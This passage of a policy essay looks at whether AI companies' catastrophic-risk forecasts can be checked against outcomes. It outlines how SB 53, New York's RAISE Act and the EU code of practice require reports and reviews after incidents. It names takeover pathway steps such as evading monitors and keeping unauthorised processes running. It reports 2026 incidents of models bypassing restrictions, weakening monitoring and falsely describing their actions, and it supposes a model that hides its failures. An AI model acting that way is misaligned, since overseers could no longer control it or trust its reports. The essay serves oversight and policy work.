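An engineer who misjudges one embankment can correct the next, but critics can object that a large enough AI catastrophe would leave nobody to correct anything, so comparing forecasts with outcomes would come too late.

Reviewers can start comparing forecasts with outcomes before any catastrophe happens. Each of Anthropic's nine pathways consists of steps, such as gaining access, avoiding the monitor and keeping an unauthorised process running. A company can forecast how often models will attempt or complete each step, then check the forecast within months. The 2026 incidents did little lasting harm, according to the companies, but they gave reviewers cases of models bypassing restrictions, weakening monitoring and giving false accounts of what they had done.

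Such precursors, however, are useful only if the next model resembles the last one. Anthropic recognised this by listing "progress is gradual" among the thirteen claims. It would doubt that claim if it fine-tuned a new model with at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as the previous one. A model that learned to hide its failures would also make the record look better just as the danger increased. Falling incident counts should therefore reassure a reviewer only if planted incidents show that detection has not worsened. A company that cannot show this must rely on safety margins chosen in advance, as the designer of a brittle slope does.

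### What laws and codes require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to the state every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. If they redact a published document, they must keep the unredacted information for five years, which preserves it for a later investigator.

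SB 53 also gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, so a break-in that injured nobody might not qualify. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a company that takes two months to notice an incident can still meet it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. SB 53 does not explicitly require a developer to revise a particular model's risk assessment after an incident.

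The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a review after the fact. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risks, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They promise to update the report when they have reason to think this justification no longer holds, for example because of a serious incident or near miss. For their most capable models, they generally have to provide an update at least every six months. They also keep the documentation for at least ten years. The public may see only a summary, so outside researchers could find it hard to compare the original claims with the outcomes.

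These duties may change. Thezvi reports that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. None of the three texts requires a company to score its earlier forecasts and publish the result. A regulator could add that duty with little extra work by requiring each new assessment to open with the previous one's claims, the exposure since then, and a judgment of whether each claim held up.
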